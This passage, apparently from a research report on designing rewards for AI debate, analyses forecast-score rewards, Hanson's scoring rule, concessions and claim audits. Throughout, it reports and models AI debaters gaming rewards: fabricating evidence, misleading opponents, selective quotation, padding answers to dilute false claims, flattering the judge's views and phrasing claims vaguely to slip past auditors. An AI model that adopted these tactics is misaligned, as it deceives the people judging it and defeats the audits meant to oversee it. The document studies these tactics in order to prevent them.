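The trainer can prevent this by calculating e from all the available evidence, including what the debaters left out. The debate that kept the judge at 50 would then earn only 0.70. But someone has to collect that evidence and decide how much each piece should count, which is often what the two sides disagree about. Two newspaper reports that each multiply the odds by 4 should move a judge from 50 to 94 per cent if they are independent, but only to 80 if one copied the other. Cheng and colleagues trained only on cases where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. Even so, their trained Llama model was off by an average of 17.5 points, down from 23.7, on unfamiliar versions of the updating rules it had learned.

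They also found that the order of the evidence affected the verdicts even of models instructed to update by Bayes' rule, under which order shouldn't matter. Debaters could therefore earn different rewards for presenting the same evidence in a different order.

Past frequency is easier to calculate. If restaurant jobs fell after 14 of 40 earlier wage rises, b is 0.35 and the reward could be:

reward = −(p₁ − b)²

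A debater can earn the maximum reward, which is zero, by telling the judge that jobs fall about a third of the time and then saying nothing about the state in question. In the courtroom example, leaving the judge at 30 per cent for every defendant earns zero, while proving who is guilty earns an average of -0.21. The size of that penalty equals the informativeness of the full investigation, so the reward penalizes debaters for everything the judge learns about the individual case.

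The debaters can also argue over which past cases count as similar. If jobs fell after 6 of the 10 rises that came during a recession, for example, using only those cases would make the target 60 per cent. Merkle and Hartman observe that the overall frequency across a mixed set of topics means very little, because it depends on which answer to each question comes first. Past frequency is more useful as the judge's starting point, because the debaters then can't earn anything by repeating it.

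With a panel, the designer can ask informed people for their own probabilities and use the average, m, as the target. But the average hides how far they disagree. It is 50 per cent if everyone says 50, and also if half say 10 and half say 90. To reward the judge for recognising the difference, the designer could also ask the judge to estimate the panel's spread. With d as that estimate and s as the panel's actual standard deviation, the reward would be:

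reward = −(p₁ − m)² − (d − s)²

Debaters could hedge by teaching the judge to say that the probability is about 50 per cent and that experts disagree widely. Contested propositions are chosen because people disagree about them, so this answer would often be nearly right. If the panel's average always falls between 40 and 60 per cent, a judge who says 50 never loses more than 0.01 on the first term. The trainer could subtract the score this answer would have received, but the remaining differences would be small and hard to distinguish from the panel's inconsistency. Even a perfect match would show only that the judge knows what the panel thinks, and the panel may be wrong.

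Of the three, only the evidence-based standard directly rewards debaters for bringing out what is particular to a case. It also requires the most resources, and it fails if nobody can agree on how to weigh the evidence.

### Admitting a weak point, or refusing to answer

A designer could instead reward a debater's behaviour, for example by giving a bonus for admitting a weakness in an argument. But debaters would then choose the admission that lowered the judge's belief in their side the least. Suppose a debater's reward is the judge's final belief in their side, plus 0.12 for an admission. Revealing that the main study failed to replicate would lower the judge's belief from 90 to 80 per cent, for a net gain of 0.02. Saying that the study could have used a larger sample might lower it by one percentage point, for a net gain of 0.11.

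If the trainer gave larger rewards for admissions that move the judge further, a debater could make a bad argument early on and collect the bonus by withdrawing it later. A safer method is to have someone who has read all the evidence make a secret list of its important weaknesses, and reward only admissions on that list. The trainer would also have to limit the number of admissions, or debaters would recite every flaw they could think of.

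A reward based on the score of the judge's forecast needs no separate bonus for admitting uncertainty. A debater who believes the right probability is 80 per cent already expects to gain from the admission that moves the judge from 90 per cent to 80. The admission about sample size earns much less because it leaves the judge nearly as overconfident as before.

Rewards for refusing to take a position need similar care. Suppose debaters can either decline to argue and receive a fixed reward of 0.04, or argue and earn the improvement in the judge's Brier score. A debater who assigns a claim probability q and can move the judge from 0.5 to q expects to earn (q − 0.5)². This is less than 0.04 when q is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the debater would decline on exactly the questions where the evidence is mixed. If declining earns nothing, the debater no longer has this reason to decline.

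A refusal also gives the judge less information than an argument for doubt. If the judge starts at 80 per cent, a debater who shows that two good studies reached opposite conclusions may bring the judge down to 50, and deserves a reward if 50 is right. Saying only that the question is difficult gives the judge no reason to change that estimate.

### Claims that may have no fact behind them

All of these rewards are based on the assumption that there is something for the judge to be unsure about. People disagree about whether this is true of moral claims, such as the claim that a country ought to accept slower growth for the sake of equality. If there are moral facts, a judge can be 60 per cent confident in such a claim, just as a mathematician can be 60 per cent confident in an unproved conjecture; otherwise, the 60 per cent must mean something else.

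Some of the judge's doubt may be about ordinary facts, such as how much growth the country would lose. The judge might accept a loss of 0.1 percentage points a year but not 1 point. The designer can separate out this doubt by asking for the judge's view at each level of loss and scoring the forecast of the loss on its own.

A judge may also be uncertain because a claim is ambiguous. "Equality" could mean equal incomes or equal opportunities, and a judge who accepts the claim in one sense but rejects it in the other might report 50 per cent. More evidence about the economy wouldn't change that number, so the debaters would help more by splitting the claim into one about incomes and one about opportunities. Conceptual disputes often involve this kind of ambiguity, as when people disagree about whether a policy that cuts workers' hours but raises their total pay has "harmed" them.

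The judge could also be predicting their own view after further thought. An answer of 60 per cent would then mean a 60 per cent chance that they will accept the claim once they have heard the remaining arguments. The trainer could score this prediction by asking the judge again after several more debates. But debaters could raise the score by making the judge stubborn, since a fixed opinion is easy to predict.

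If none of these readings fits, the judge may care about both growth and equality and feel torn. The evidence-based standard can't determine how uncertain the judge should be, because nobody knows how much more often a convincing argument for equality would turn up if the claim were true than if it were false. There are also no past cases with known answers. A panel could report its opinions, but an even split between two firm views wouldn't show that each member should give a probability of 50 per cent. For such claims, the designer could let the judge name the values that the answer depends on instead of giving a probability.

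## Keeping the debaters opposed and dividing the credit

When debaters are rewarded by the score of the judge's forecast, two who share an estimate both expect to do best if the judge adopts it, so neither gains by beating the other. If they only state their estimate, the judge hears nothing that could show it to be wrong. Both also get the same reward, even if only one of them looked for evidence.

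### Concessions raise accuracy

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but they advise against tuning debaters for the judge's accuracy. Their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which made the judge's choice easy. Suppose a judge is right in 75 per cent of debates in which both sides defend their answers, and always right when the debater with the wrong answer concedes. If that debater concedes in 40 per cent of all debates, accuracy rises to 85 per cent, although neither debater has become better at exposing errors. A researcher who kept whichever instructions gave the highest accuracy could end up favouring those that make debaters concede.

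Small changes could trigger this behaviour. When the researchers reworded part of the instructions for lone advisers, concessions appeared on a further 3 per cent of the questions. On general-knowledge and mathematics questions, where a wrong answer is hard to defend, they couldn't stop the concessions by changing the instructions. The researchers attribute this to the models' earlier training in honesty. They preferred questions about long stories partly because a long story usually contains quotations that make a wrong answer look plausible.

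They recommend tuning debaters for their Elo rating instead. In this system, which chess players use, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time. Each debater argues both sides of every question, so one that concedes whenever it is assigned the wrong answer loses about half its debates, which lowers its rating. A trainer can also calculate the rating without an answer key, including for contested propositions.

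Khan and colleagues reviewed their human judges' mistakes. In 67 per cent of the wrong verdicts after debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In 26 per cent, that debater hadn't responded adequately to the other side. Debaters therefore need to practise choosing quotations and responding to opponents, and an opponent who gives up offers no practice at either.

### The economic case for advocates

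Economists have a separate argument for paying people to take sides. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how a decision-maker should pay people to look for evidence. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, set out the argument and extend it. The decision-maker can't tie pay to what an investigator finds, because nobody could prove the findings to an outsider, but can tie it to the decision that follows. Evidence for and against a change cancels out, so an investigator who finds both leaves the decision the same as if they had found nothing.

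Suppose a government may raise its minimum wage, cut it or leave it alone. Searching for evidence for a rise and searching for evidence for a cut each cost $1,000 and succeed 40 per cent of the time. The government changes the wage only if it receives evidence on one side and not the other. A single investigator receives a bonus if the wage changes in either direction.

| | Chance of the bonus | Smallest bonus that pays for a full search | Expected total pay |
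|---|---|---|---|
| One investigator, one search | 40% | | |
| One investigator, both searches | 48% | $12,500 | $6,000 |
| Two advocates, one search each | 24% each | $4,167 each | $2,000 |

The single investigator's second search raises the chance of a bonus by only eight percentage points, so the bonus has to be very large to make that search worthwhile. An advocate who gets a bonus only if the decision goes their way has no chance of one without searching and a 24 per cent chance after searching, so a much smaller bonus is enough. If each search succeeded half the time, the second search wouldn't improve the single investigator's chances, and no bonus would make it worthwhile.

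This supports a belief-change reward. But the investigator's pay in the example depends on which decision the government makes, not on whether the decision turns out to be right. A forecast-score reward doesn't have the same problem. Suppose an investigator has already moved a judge to 80 per cent and could now look for contrary evidence, with a 25 per cent chance of finding it. Finding it would bring the judge down to 50, and finding none would bring the judge up to 90. Looking improves the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.13, so the investigator has a reason to look even though finding contrary evidence would undo some of the earlier work. The economic case for advocates is therefore strongest for claims that never resolve.

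### When a debater should concede

If both debaters are rewarded for the judge's accuracy, the designer may want a debater to concede. A debater who thinks their own side is wrong has useful information, and a judge who needs an answer today is better off hearing it than a clever defence of a falsehood. Khan and colleagues' advice is about how to train debaters and test debate as a method, so it doesn't imply that debaters should never concede when people rely on their arguments.

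Whether concessions help depends on how reliable the debaters' beliefs are. Suppose two copies of a model share the right belief on 80 questions out of 100 and the same wrong belief on the other 20. If the copy assigned to the side it disbelieves always concedes, the judge follows the shared belief every time and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. If neither copy ever concedes, suppose the judge gets half of those 20 questions right. The judge's total is then 82 if it also gets 90 per cent of the other 80 right, which is slightly better than with concessions, but only 70 if it gets 75 per cent of them right, which is much worse.

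A designer can't do this calculation for contested propositions, because nobody knows which of the model's beliefs are mistaken. A compromise is to let debaters concede particular points but require them to present the best remaining evidence for their side. A debater can then tell the judge that a study failed to replicate and still look for other studies that support its side, which no other speaker is doing.

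### Paying each speaker for the change they cause

Beniers and colleagues show that advocates need a separate reward for rebuttal. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other can at best bring the decision back to the status quo, so a bonus for outright victory gives the second advocate no reason to keep looking. Paying both advocates whenever the status quo survives would fix this, but it would also pay them for doing nothing. Beniers and colleagues propose having the advocates search in turn and setting the second one's bonus after seeing what the first one found. This avoids overpaying, but it either takes longer or collects less evidence.

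Similarly, if the first debater moves the judge from 50 to 80 per cent and the right probability is 60, the second debater should earn something for bringing the judge back to 60, even though the judge still leans towards the first debater's side.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a payment rule that does this. He designed it for forecasters who take turns to revise a shared probability. Each one receives the score of their own report minus the score of the report before it. In a debate, the judge states the probability, so the trainer would pay each speaker for the change in score between the judge's forecasts before and after their speech. With the base-2 log score, the payments are:

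| Speaker | Judge's forecast | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 0.8 | +0.68 | −1.32 |
| B | 0.8 to 0.6 | −0.42 | +1.00 |
| Total | 0.5 to 0.6 | +0.26 | −0.32 |

The total depends only on the first and last forecasts. If a is the judge's forecast after A speaks, then

[S(a) − S(p₀)] + [S(p₁) − S(a)] = S(p₁) − S(p₀)

The same cancellation happens however many speeches there are, so a debater can't increase their reward by splitting one argument into five speeches, or by moving the judge's probability up and then back down. When the judge starts at 50 per cent, the debaters' combined reward can never exceed 1 bit.

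The rule also restores some of the opposition that a shared score removes. If the right probability is 60 per cent, A's speech in the table has an expected reward of −0.12 bits and B's has 0.15. A would have expected to gain 0.03 by moving the judge only to 60, so A loses by exaggerating and B gains by correcting the exaggeration. If the right probability is 80 per cent, B expects to lose 0.13 by pulling the judge away from it. A belief-change reward would give B 0.2 in both cases.

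But the debaters are opposed only while there is an error to correct. If the judge's probability after A speaks matches B's own, B can't expect to earn anything by speaking. Two copies of one model with the same documents will often be in this position, so the second speaker may get little useful training.

### When it pays to hold evidence back

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) explain in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that honest reporting is the best strategy under Hanson's rule only for traders who ignore how their reports affect what they can earn later. A debater with several turns has the same reason to consider later rewards.

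Suppose the question is whether a program has a security hole. One of its two functions receives data from outside, and one lacks a safety check. There is a hole only if these are the same function. A knows which function receives the data, and B knows which one lacks the check. Either fact alone leaves the judge at 50 per cent, but together they settle the question. The debater who reveals their fact first gets no credit, and the other then gets the full 1 bit for revealing theirs. If A has another turn after B, A does better to wait. B has the same reason to wait, so the judge may never hear either fact.

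Evidence that points the same way has the opposite effect, giving each debater a reason to speak early instead of holding back. Suppose A and B each have an independent piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 4. The first speaker moves the judge from 50 to 80 per cent and the second from 80 to 94. If 94 per cent is the right probability, the first expects to earn 0.56 bits and the second only 0.12. Their evidence is equally strong, so the reward is a poor measure of what each contributed.

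A debater can also gain by misleading an opponent. Suppose A thinks a claim is 80 per cent likely but first persuades the judge to lower their estimate from 50 to 20. B believes this and pushes the judge down to 10. A then reveals the real evidence, and the judge rises to 80. By A's own estimate, its two speeches earn 1.04 bits on average, compared with 0.28 for moving the judge straight to 80, and B loses the difference. This works only if B believes the misleading speech, so B may learn to resist it during training.

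The trainer can reduce these problems by having each debater submit their evidence before seeing the other's. Separate copies of a model judge then read A's evidence alone, B's alone and both together. The trainer calculates what each debater would have earned by going first and by going second, and gives them the average, which game theorists call the Shapley value. In the program example, each debater earns half a bit for revealing their fact and nothing for hiding it. In the other example, each earns 0.34 bits. The method needs extra verdicts, which are easy to get from a model but not from people, who can't forget what they have heard. It also works badly for rebuttals, which make little sense to a judge who hasn't heard the argument they answer.

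### Mixing a win reward with a forecast score

Another way to keep the debaters opposed is to add a small reward for winning. With w as the size of that reward and the Brier score as the forecast score, the formulas are:

reward for the debater arguing for the claim = w × p₁ − (p₁ − outcome)²

reward for the debater arguing against it = w × (1 − p₁) − (p₁ − outcome)²

If both debaters think the claim has probability q, the first expects to earn

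w × p₁ − (p₁ − q)² − q(1 − q)

This is highest when p₁ = q + w/2. The same calculation for the second debater gives p₁ = q − w/2. So the win reward moves their targets apart by w, as long as both targets stay between 0 and 1.

If both debaters think a claim is 80 per cent likely and w is 0.2, one wants the judge at 90 per cent and the other wants 70. They compete within that range, but if the judge reaches 95, both gain by lowering the judge's estimate. If one debater is much more skilful and gets what they want, the judge ends up 10 points from the right answer, which worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01. Doubling w to 0.4 moves the targets to 100 and 60 per cent and raises the possible loss to 0.04. At a w of 2, the forecast score no longer limits the debaters, and the one arguing for a claim always wants the judge to be certain of it, whatever that debater believes.

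The best value of w is unknown, because no published experiment appears to have tested this mixture. Early in training, debaters might learn mainly to win even when w is small, because the win reward changes with every shift in the judge's belief, while the forecast score depends on a noisy outcome.

### A critic who is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a partly cooperative game. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second model, the critic, decides whether to agree or disagree, and then both argue for the positions they chose. A weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Neither debater has to defend a position it thinks is false, and both can win or lose.

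The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, and the judge could see each problem in full. Elasky and colleagues compared the game with a proposer arguing alone. They measured the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
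|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be chance. The larger Qwen pair's gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three pairings that improved, the judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution teaches the proposer to produce more like it.

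Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two that didn't improve, the critic had almost no advantage and the judge tended to summarise the critic's speech instead of checking it. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. The explanation is tentative, as the researchers acknowledge, because it rests on only five pairings.

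Rebuttals after the critic's opening speech made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. A designer who only needs a verdict could therefore stop after one critique.

The study shows that a critic can help without having to object every time. But it didn't include a critic required to disagree, so it doesn't show that letting the critic choose caused the improvement. It also involved no training. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, training made critics hostile even when they were instructed to confirm correct solutions, and a critic that is free to agree might also become hostile if the reward favoured objecting.

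In such a game, when the debaters disagree, the one the judge sides with could earn 1 and the other lose 1. When they agree, neither would earn anything, and both would lose 1 if the solution later proved wrong. If the judge is right in 80 per cent of disagreements, a critic does better to object whenever they think the solution has more than about a 27 per cent chance of being wrong. Without the penalty for shared mistakes, that threshold would be 50 per cent. The penalty therefore controls how readily the critic objects, but the trainer can apply it only when the correct answer becomes known.

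### Assigned and chosen sides

Another risk of letting debaters choose their sides is that they choose whatever the judge already believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue work that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their views several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently.

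They then let each model choose a side and told it to persuade a judge. When they described the judge as someone likely to hold the opposite view, the models often switched from their own position to the judge's. Without a description of the judge, they rarely switched. Two of the models switched more often when they would face an opponent, and the other two when they wouldn't, so expecting a rebuttal didn't reliably keep them to their own views.

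If both debaters choose this way, both may end up on the judge's side, leaving no one to argue the other. A belief-change reward would encourage this, because it is easy to end with the judge believing you if you agree with the judge. With a forecast-score reward, the choice of side doesn't affect the reward, so debaters gain nothing by flattering the judge.

Assigning the sides guarantees an opponent but makes some debaters argue for things they don't believe. In the debates that followed, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own views. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 85 per cent of the time, regardless of which models debated and which sides they took. Its own opinions probably decided many of the debates. If it shared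 the debaters' opinions, they would have seemed more persuasive when arguing for them, even if insincere arguments are no harder to make.

Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing which ones the debaters believed. It rated the arguments debaters made against their own views as clearer and more relevant, and found that they attacked the opposing case more. So assigning sides doesn't necessarily produce weak arguments. The questions had no answer key, so the experiment can't show which arrangement would make a judge more accurate.

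When debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. A trainer who uses a belief-change reward should therefore have both debaters write at the same time, or swap the order and average the results, to avoid rewarding a debater for speaking last. Hanson's rule discourages debaters from exploiting this bias, because moving the judge away from the right probability lowers their expected reward.

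A designer can sometimes avoid choosing between assigning sides and letting debaters pick them by finding debaters who already disagree. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of Dewatripont and Tirole's work, concludes that a decision-maker can hire partisans more cheaply than impartial experts. For a debate about the tariff, a trainer could ask several models for their probabilities beforehand and pair one that gives 70 per cent with one that gives 30. Each would then have an honest reason to challenge the other, even if both were rewarded only for the accuracy of the judge's forecast. On questions where all the available models agree, the trainer would still have to assign one of them to argue the other side.

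## Penalising claims that an audit finds false

Debaters who sincerely disagree may still invent a study to win the judge over, and neither rewarding them for changing the judge's belief nor rewarding them for the judge's forecast score reliably discourages this. Penalising claims that an audit finds false can discourage it reliably, if the trainer sets the penalty high enough and the auditor is accurate.

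### What the auditor checks

Once a debate is over, the trainer follows four steps:

1. Split the transcript into separate claims.
2. Pick some of the claims at random.
3. Check each one against sources.
4. Deduct a fixed amount from the debater's reward for each false claim.

The auditor can be a person, a language model with access to the documents, or ordinary software. Suppose training uses 10,000 debates with 20 claims in each. Checking 5 per cent of the claims by hand, at ten minutes a claim, would take about 1,700 hours, so a model will usually do most of the checking.

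The trainer also has to define a false claim. In the Old Bailey experiment, where a model prosecutor tried to persuade a model juror, Wei and colleagues gave the auditor the complete list of evidence. They found that a model couldn't reliably pick out fabrications when simply asked to, so they wrote detailed rules for sorting claims. A claim counted as false information only if it added a specific, checkable fact that wasn't on the list, such as a named person, a document or a date. Unjustified conclusions and insinuations like calling something "suspicious" didn't count. In doubtful cases the auditor had to decide in the prosecutor's favour.

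A separate check covered misrepresentation, which means distorting evidence that exists. Suppose a witness saw a man of similar build to the defendant near a shop. A prosecutor who says the witness identified the defendant is misrepresenting the evidence, while one who says the sighting points towards the defendant is only drawing an inference.

These rules depend on a complete list, so that anything missing from it must be invented. A debate about the minimum wage has no such list, so an auditor who can't find a study doesn't know whether it is fake or just obscure. The trainer could require debaters to name a source for every factual claim. The auditor would then only need to check that the source exists and supports the claim.

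### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a false claim raises a debater's reward by g. The auditor checks a share a of all claims, recognises a false one with probability d, and deducts L for it. The debater gains g and expects to lose a × d × L, so lying doesn't pay if

L > g / (a × d)

For example, a debater whose lie moves the judge by 20 percentage points gains 0.2 under a belief-change reward. If the auditor checks 5 per cent of claims and recognises 80 per cent of the false ones among them, then making the lie unprofitable on average requires a penalty above 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 5, which is five times the most a debater could earn from the whole debate.

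Honest debaters get penalised too, because auditors make mistakes. If the auditor wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the true claims it checks, a debater who makes 20 true claims loses an average of 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 per debate, half of what the liar stood to gain.

Checking more claims doesn't reduce that average, because the penalty can shrink as the audit rate rises:

| Share of claims audited | Penalty needed | Honest debater's average loss | Chance of at least one wrongful penalty |
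|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 25% | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.1 | 33% |

More auditing makes penalties smaller but more frequent. To lower the honest debater's average loss, the trainer needs more accurate audits, and one option is to deduct only when a second auditor agrees. If the two auditors made independent mistakes at the same rates, they would both recognise 64 per cent of false claims and both wrongly reject only 0.04 per cent of true ones. At a 5 per cent audit rate, the penalty would rise to 6.25, but the honest debater's average loss would fall to 0.0025. Two copies of one model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

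Frequent audits also help a model learn not to lie. At a 5 per cent audit rate, a lie escapes punishment in 24 debates out of 25. The deterrence condition describes a debater who knows these odds, but a model in training learns only from the rewards it has received so far. It could learn to lie before an audit first catches it. A trainer could therefore audit more often at the start of training than later.

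The trainer can also focus audits on the claims that move the judge most. With a penalty of 5 and the same 80 per cent detection, a claim that moves the judge by 40 points needs a 10 per cent chance of an audit, while one that moves the judge by 2 points needs only 0.5 per cent. The trainer can measure a claim's effect by having a fresh copy of a model judge read the debate without that claim.

A similar problem arises when students grade each other's work and teaching assistants check a few of the grades. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) proved in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* that the assistants have less work if the chance of a check depends on the grade a student reports. Their model also covers laziness, which matters for debaters because some fabrications are careless mistakes. A student can make the effort to study the assignment or just report the more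 common grade, and earns a reward only if an assistant checks the grade and agrees with it.

Suppose a student who studies the assignment would match the assistant's grade 82 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't would match it 58 per cent of the time. Studying then raises the chance of a match by 24 percentage points. If the reward for a match is 1 and the effort of studying lowers the student's utility by 0.06, the assistant must check at least a quarter of the grades (0.06 / 0.24) to make studying worthwhile. If the effort lowers it by more than 0.24, even checking every grade isn't enough. A debater deciding whether to search for a source before making a claim faces the same choice, and a noisy auditor makes the search less worthwhile.

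### Penalties in the Old Bailey experiment

Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each type of misaligned tactic that the auditor found in a game. Over 200 training steps, the number of these types used per game fell by 56.7 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and by 55.3 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter one.

The prosecutors still became more persuasive, but the average shift in the juror's belief grew by only 27.3 and 26.0 per cent. Without the penalty, and with a shorter prompt, it had grown by about three-quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger one. When prosecutors had first trained on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini, their misaligned tactics fell further, by 72.1 and 60.5 per cent, and their persuasiveness rose more, by 31.0 and 48.5 per cent.

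Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what probability to report. Distortive tactics, such as inventing or misrepresenting evidence, were harder to remove, even though they are the ones an audit of factual claims is meant to catch.

The design of the penalty may be partly responsible. The deduction for false information was the same whether the prosecutor invented one fact or six, so inventions after the first added no penalty. The deduction was also small compared with the possible gain from lying. The sceptical juror's belief started at 10 per cent, so the prosecutor could gain up to 0.9. Even if the auditor caught every lie, a deduction of 0.3 wouldn't deter a set of inventions that raised the juror's belief by 0.4. A separate deduction for each false claim, large enough to meet the deterrence condition, would be a stronger test.

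Training the prosecutors to recognise fabrications had improved that skill but barely changed their behaviour. The invented claims averaged about 10 words and the real evidence about 33, so a model could have learned to tell them apart by length. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues added real evidence with one detail changed to the training data, as well as accurate paraphrases. The penalty, by contrast, improved the prosecutors' behaviour without significantly improving recognition. A debater that sometimes lies and sometimes makes honest mistakes may need both kinds of training.

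One weakness of the experiment is that the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and the auditor. Unlike the juror, the auditor saw all the evidence. But if the model tends to read an exaggerated paraphrase as accurate, the exaggeration both persuades the juror and goes unpenalised.

People who reviewed the auditor's verdicts agreed with 91 per cent of them for the six most common tactics, and two of the four models whose games they reviewed had trained with the penalty. That is reassuring, but the reviewers could see the auditor's verdicts, which may have influenced them. The penalised models were also only halfway through their 200 training steps, and further training gives a prosecutor more time to discover what the auditor overlooks. The main results were similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror, but testing a different auditor would be a more useful check.

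### Checking every quotation

Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a quotation tool that serves as a simple audit. It searches the story for the debater's exact words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labels the quotation as verified or unverified. This takes so little computation that the tool can check every quotation. Debaters receive no separate penalty for a fake quotation, but the judge is told to trust only verified ones, so a fake should not help the debater.

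Khan and colleagues tested how much the tool mattered by changing what debaters could submit. Model judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because debaters could more easily lie for the wrong answer. The judges were most accurate when debaters could quote but not argue, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side even when the quotations were real. Stronger debaters also used more verified quotations and made up a smaller share of what they quoted.

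Most of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mainly on quotations. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions, so a trainer shouldn't rely only on labelling quotations as unverified. The software could delete these quotations before the judge reads them, or the trainer could reduce the debater's reward for each one.

A matching quotation shows that a source contains the quoted words, but not that the debater used them fairly. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators and experimental data as evidence for debates about subjects other than stories. In a minimum-wage debate, software could check a debater's figures against a published payroll table almost as easily as it checks quotations.

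### Diluting a falsehood

Researchers already use claim-by-claim audits to train models to write accurate long answers, and some of their formulas would be easy for a debater to exploit. The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) includes the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. Suppose a debater makes four claims, one of them false:

| Version of the speech | Supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1) |
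|---|---|
| Three true claims and one false | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |
| The false claim removed | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| The false claim kept and 16 trivial truths added | 19 ÷ 21 = 0.90 |

Padding a speech with true claims raises the reward more than removing a false one. The full reward also includes a term for relevance and quality, which may discourage padding, and an optional term for detail, which encourages it. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) averages a factual score over all the sentences in a model's reasoning, so true sentences also reduce the effect of a false one there.

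A fixed deduction for each false claim avoids this, as long as the auditor checks a fixed share of the claims. If the auditor instead checks one claim per debate, a debater who makes 40 claims rather than 20 halves the chance that a given false claim is checked.

Another option is an all-or-nothing reward, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) includes in its comparisons. The model earns this reward only if a verifier finds no contradiction between its answer and the evidence. Under this rule, a debater can't offset a lie by adding trivial truths. But an honest debater who makes 20 claims, each with a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, would lose the reward in about a third of debates. The rule also adds no further penalty when a debater who has already told one lie tells another.

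Training of this kind may be less effective than it looks. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods and then compared them on the same Llama model. Overall, none was significantly better than the untrained model. With the formula in the table above, the model included supported but irrelevant claims in 36 per cent of its biographies. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered the measured share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that produced long answers.

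These results don't rule out the formula, since Amatya and colleagues gave that method only a tenth of its published training. But they found that switching the evidence source or the judging model changed the scores more than any training method did. So before using an audit as a reward, a trainer should check whether a second auditor with different sources reaches the same verdicts.

### What audits miss

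Debaters can mislead a judge without saying anything false, by leaving out evidence, and an auditor who only looks for false claims can't penalise that. In the case of the sailor's stolen clothes, the smaller Old Bailey prosecutor had earlier invented a handwritten confession and surveillance video. After training with penalties, it mentioned neither, but its first two speeches still raised the juror's belief in guilt from 10 to 82 per cent. They left out the testimony of one defendant's wife, who said that she had carried the bag into the front room and didn't know how it got into the back room, where the police found the clothes.

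Selective quotation works in the same way. The dishonest advisers in Khan and colleagues' experiment often quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that refuted it. Failure to draw out the key evidence contributed to 74 per cent of the mistakes judges made after hearing a lone adviser. An opposing debater is a partial remedy, because it has a reason to supply the missing evidence. But it can do so only if it knows about the evidence and recognises its importance.

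An auditor can use a checklist to look for omissions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an answer with a list of verified facts and marks each fact as consistent, contradictory or missing. In a debate, the trainer could penalise debaters who had access to an important fact and left it out. The paper builds its list from claims in the model's earlier answers, so the list can't include anything the model never mentions. For a debate, somebody would have to compile the list from the documents and decide which facts were important enough to include.

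Vague claims are hard to refute. A debater who says that "several studies found serious harm" hasn't specified which studies or how much harm. Wei and colleagues' auditor would tend to accept this claim, because it gives the prosecutor the benefit of the doubt. A prompt in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instructs a model to mark vague or general claims as unsupported. Under that rule, debaters couldn't avoid a penalty by being vague, but they would also be penalised for saying that the evidence is mixed, which may be the most accurate thing to say. The trainer could instead let debaters make a vague claim precise or withdraw it before the audit.

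No source can show whether higher pay for some workers justifies lost jobs for others, so an auditor must not rule on it. But value claims often contain factual ones. A debater who condemns "the cruel job losses this law caused" is asserting that the law caused job losses. Unless the auditor separates the factual claim from the judgement, debaters will learn to avoid penalties by phrasing false claims as value judgements.

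### Charging for confidence

A fixed penalty that is just large enough to deter lies is also too small to deter guesses. In the earlier example, a penalty slightly above 5 makes it unprofitable to assert a claim the debater knows is false. If the debater thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false, the expected penalty falls by half, to about 0.1, and asserting it as a fact still gains 0.2. Deterring that guess would take a penalty above 10.

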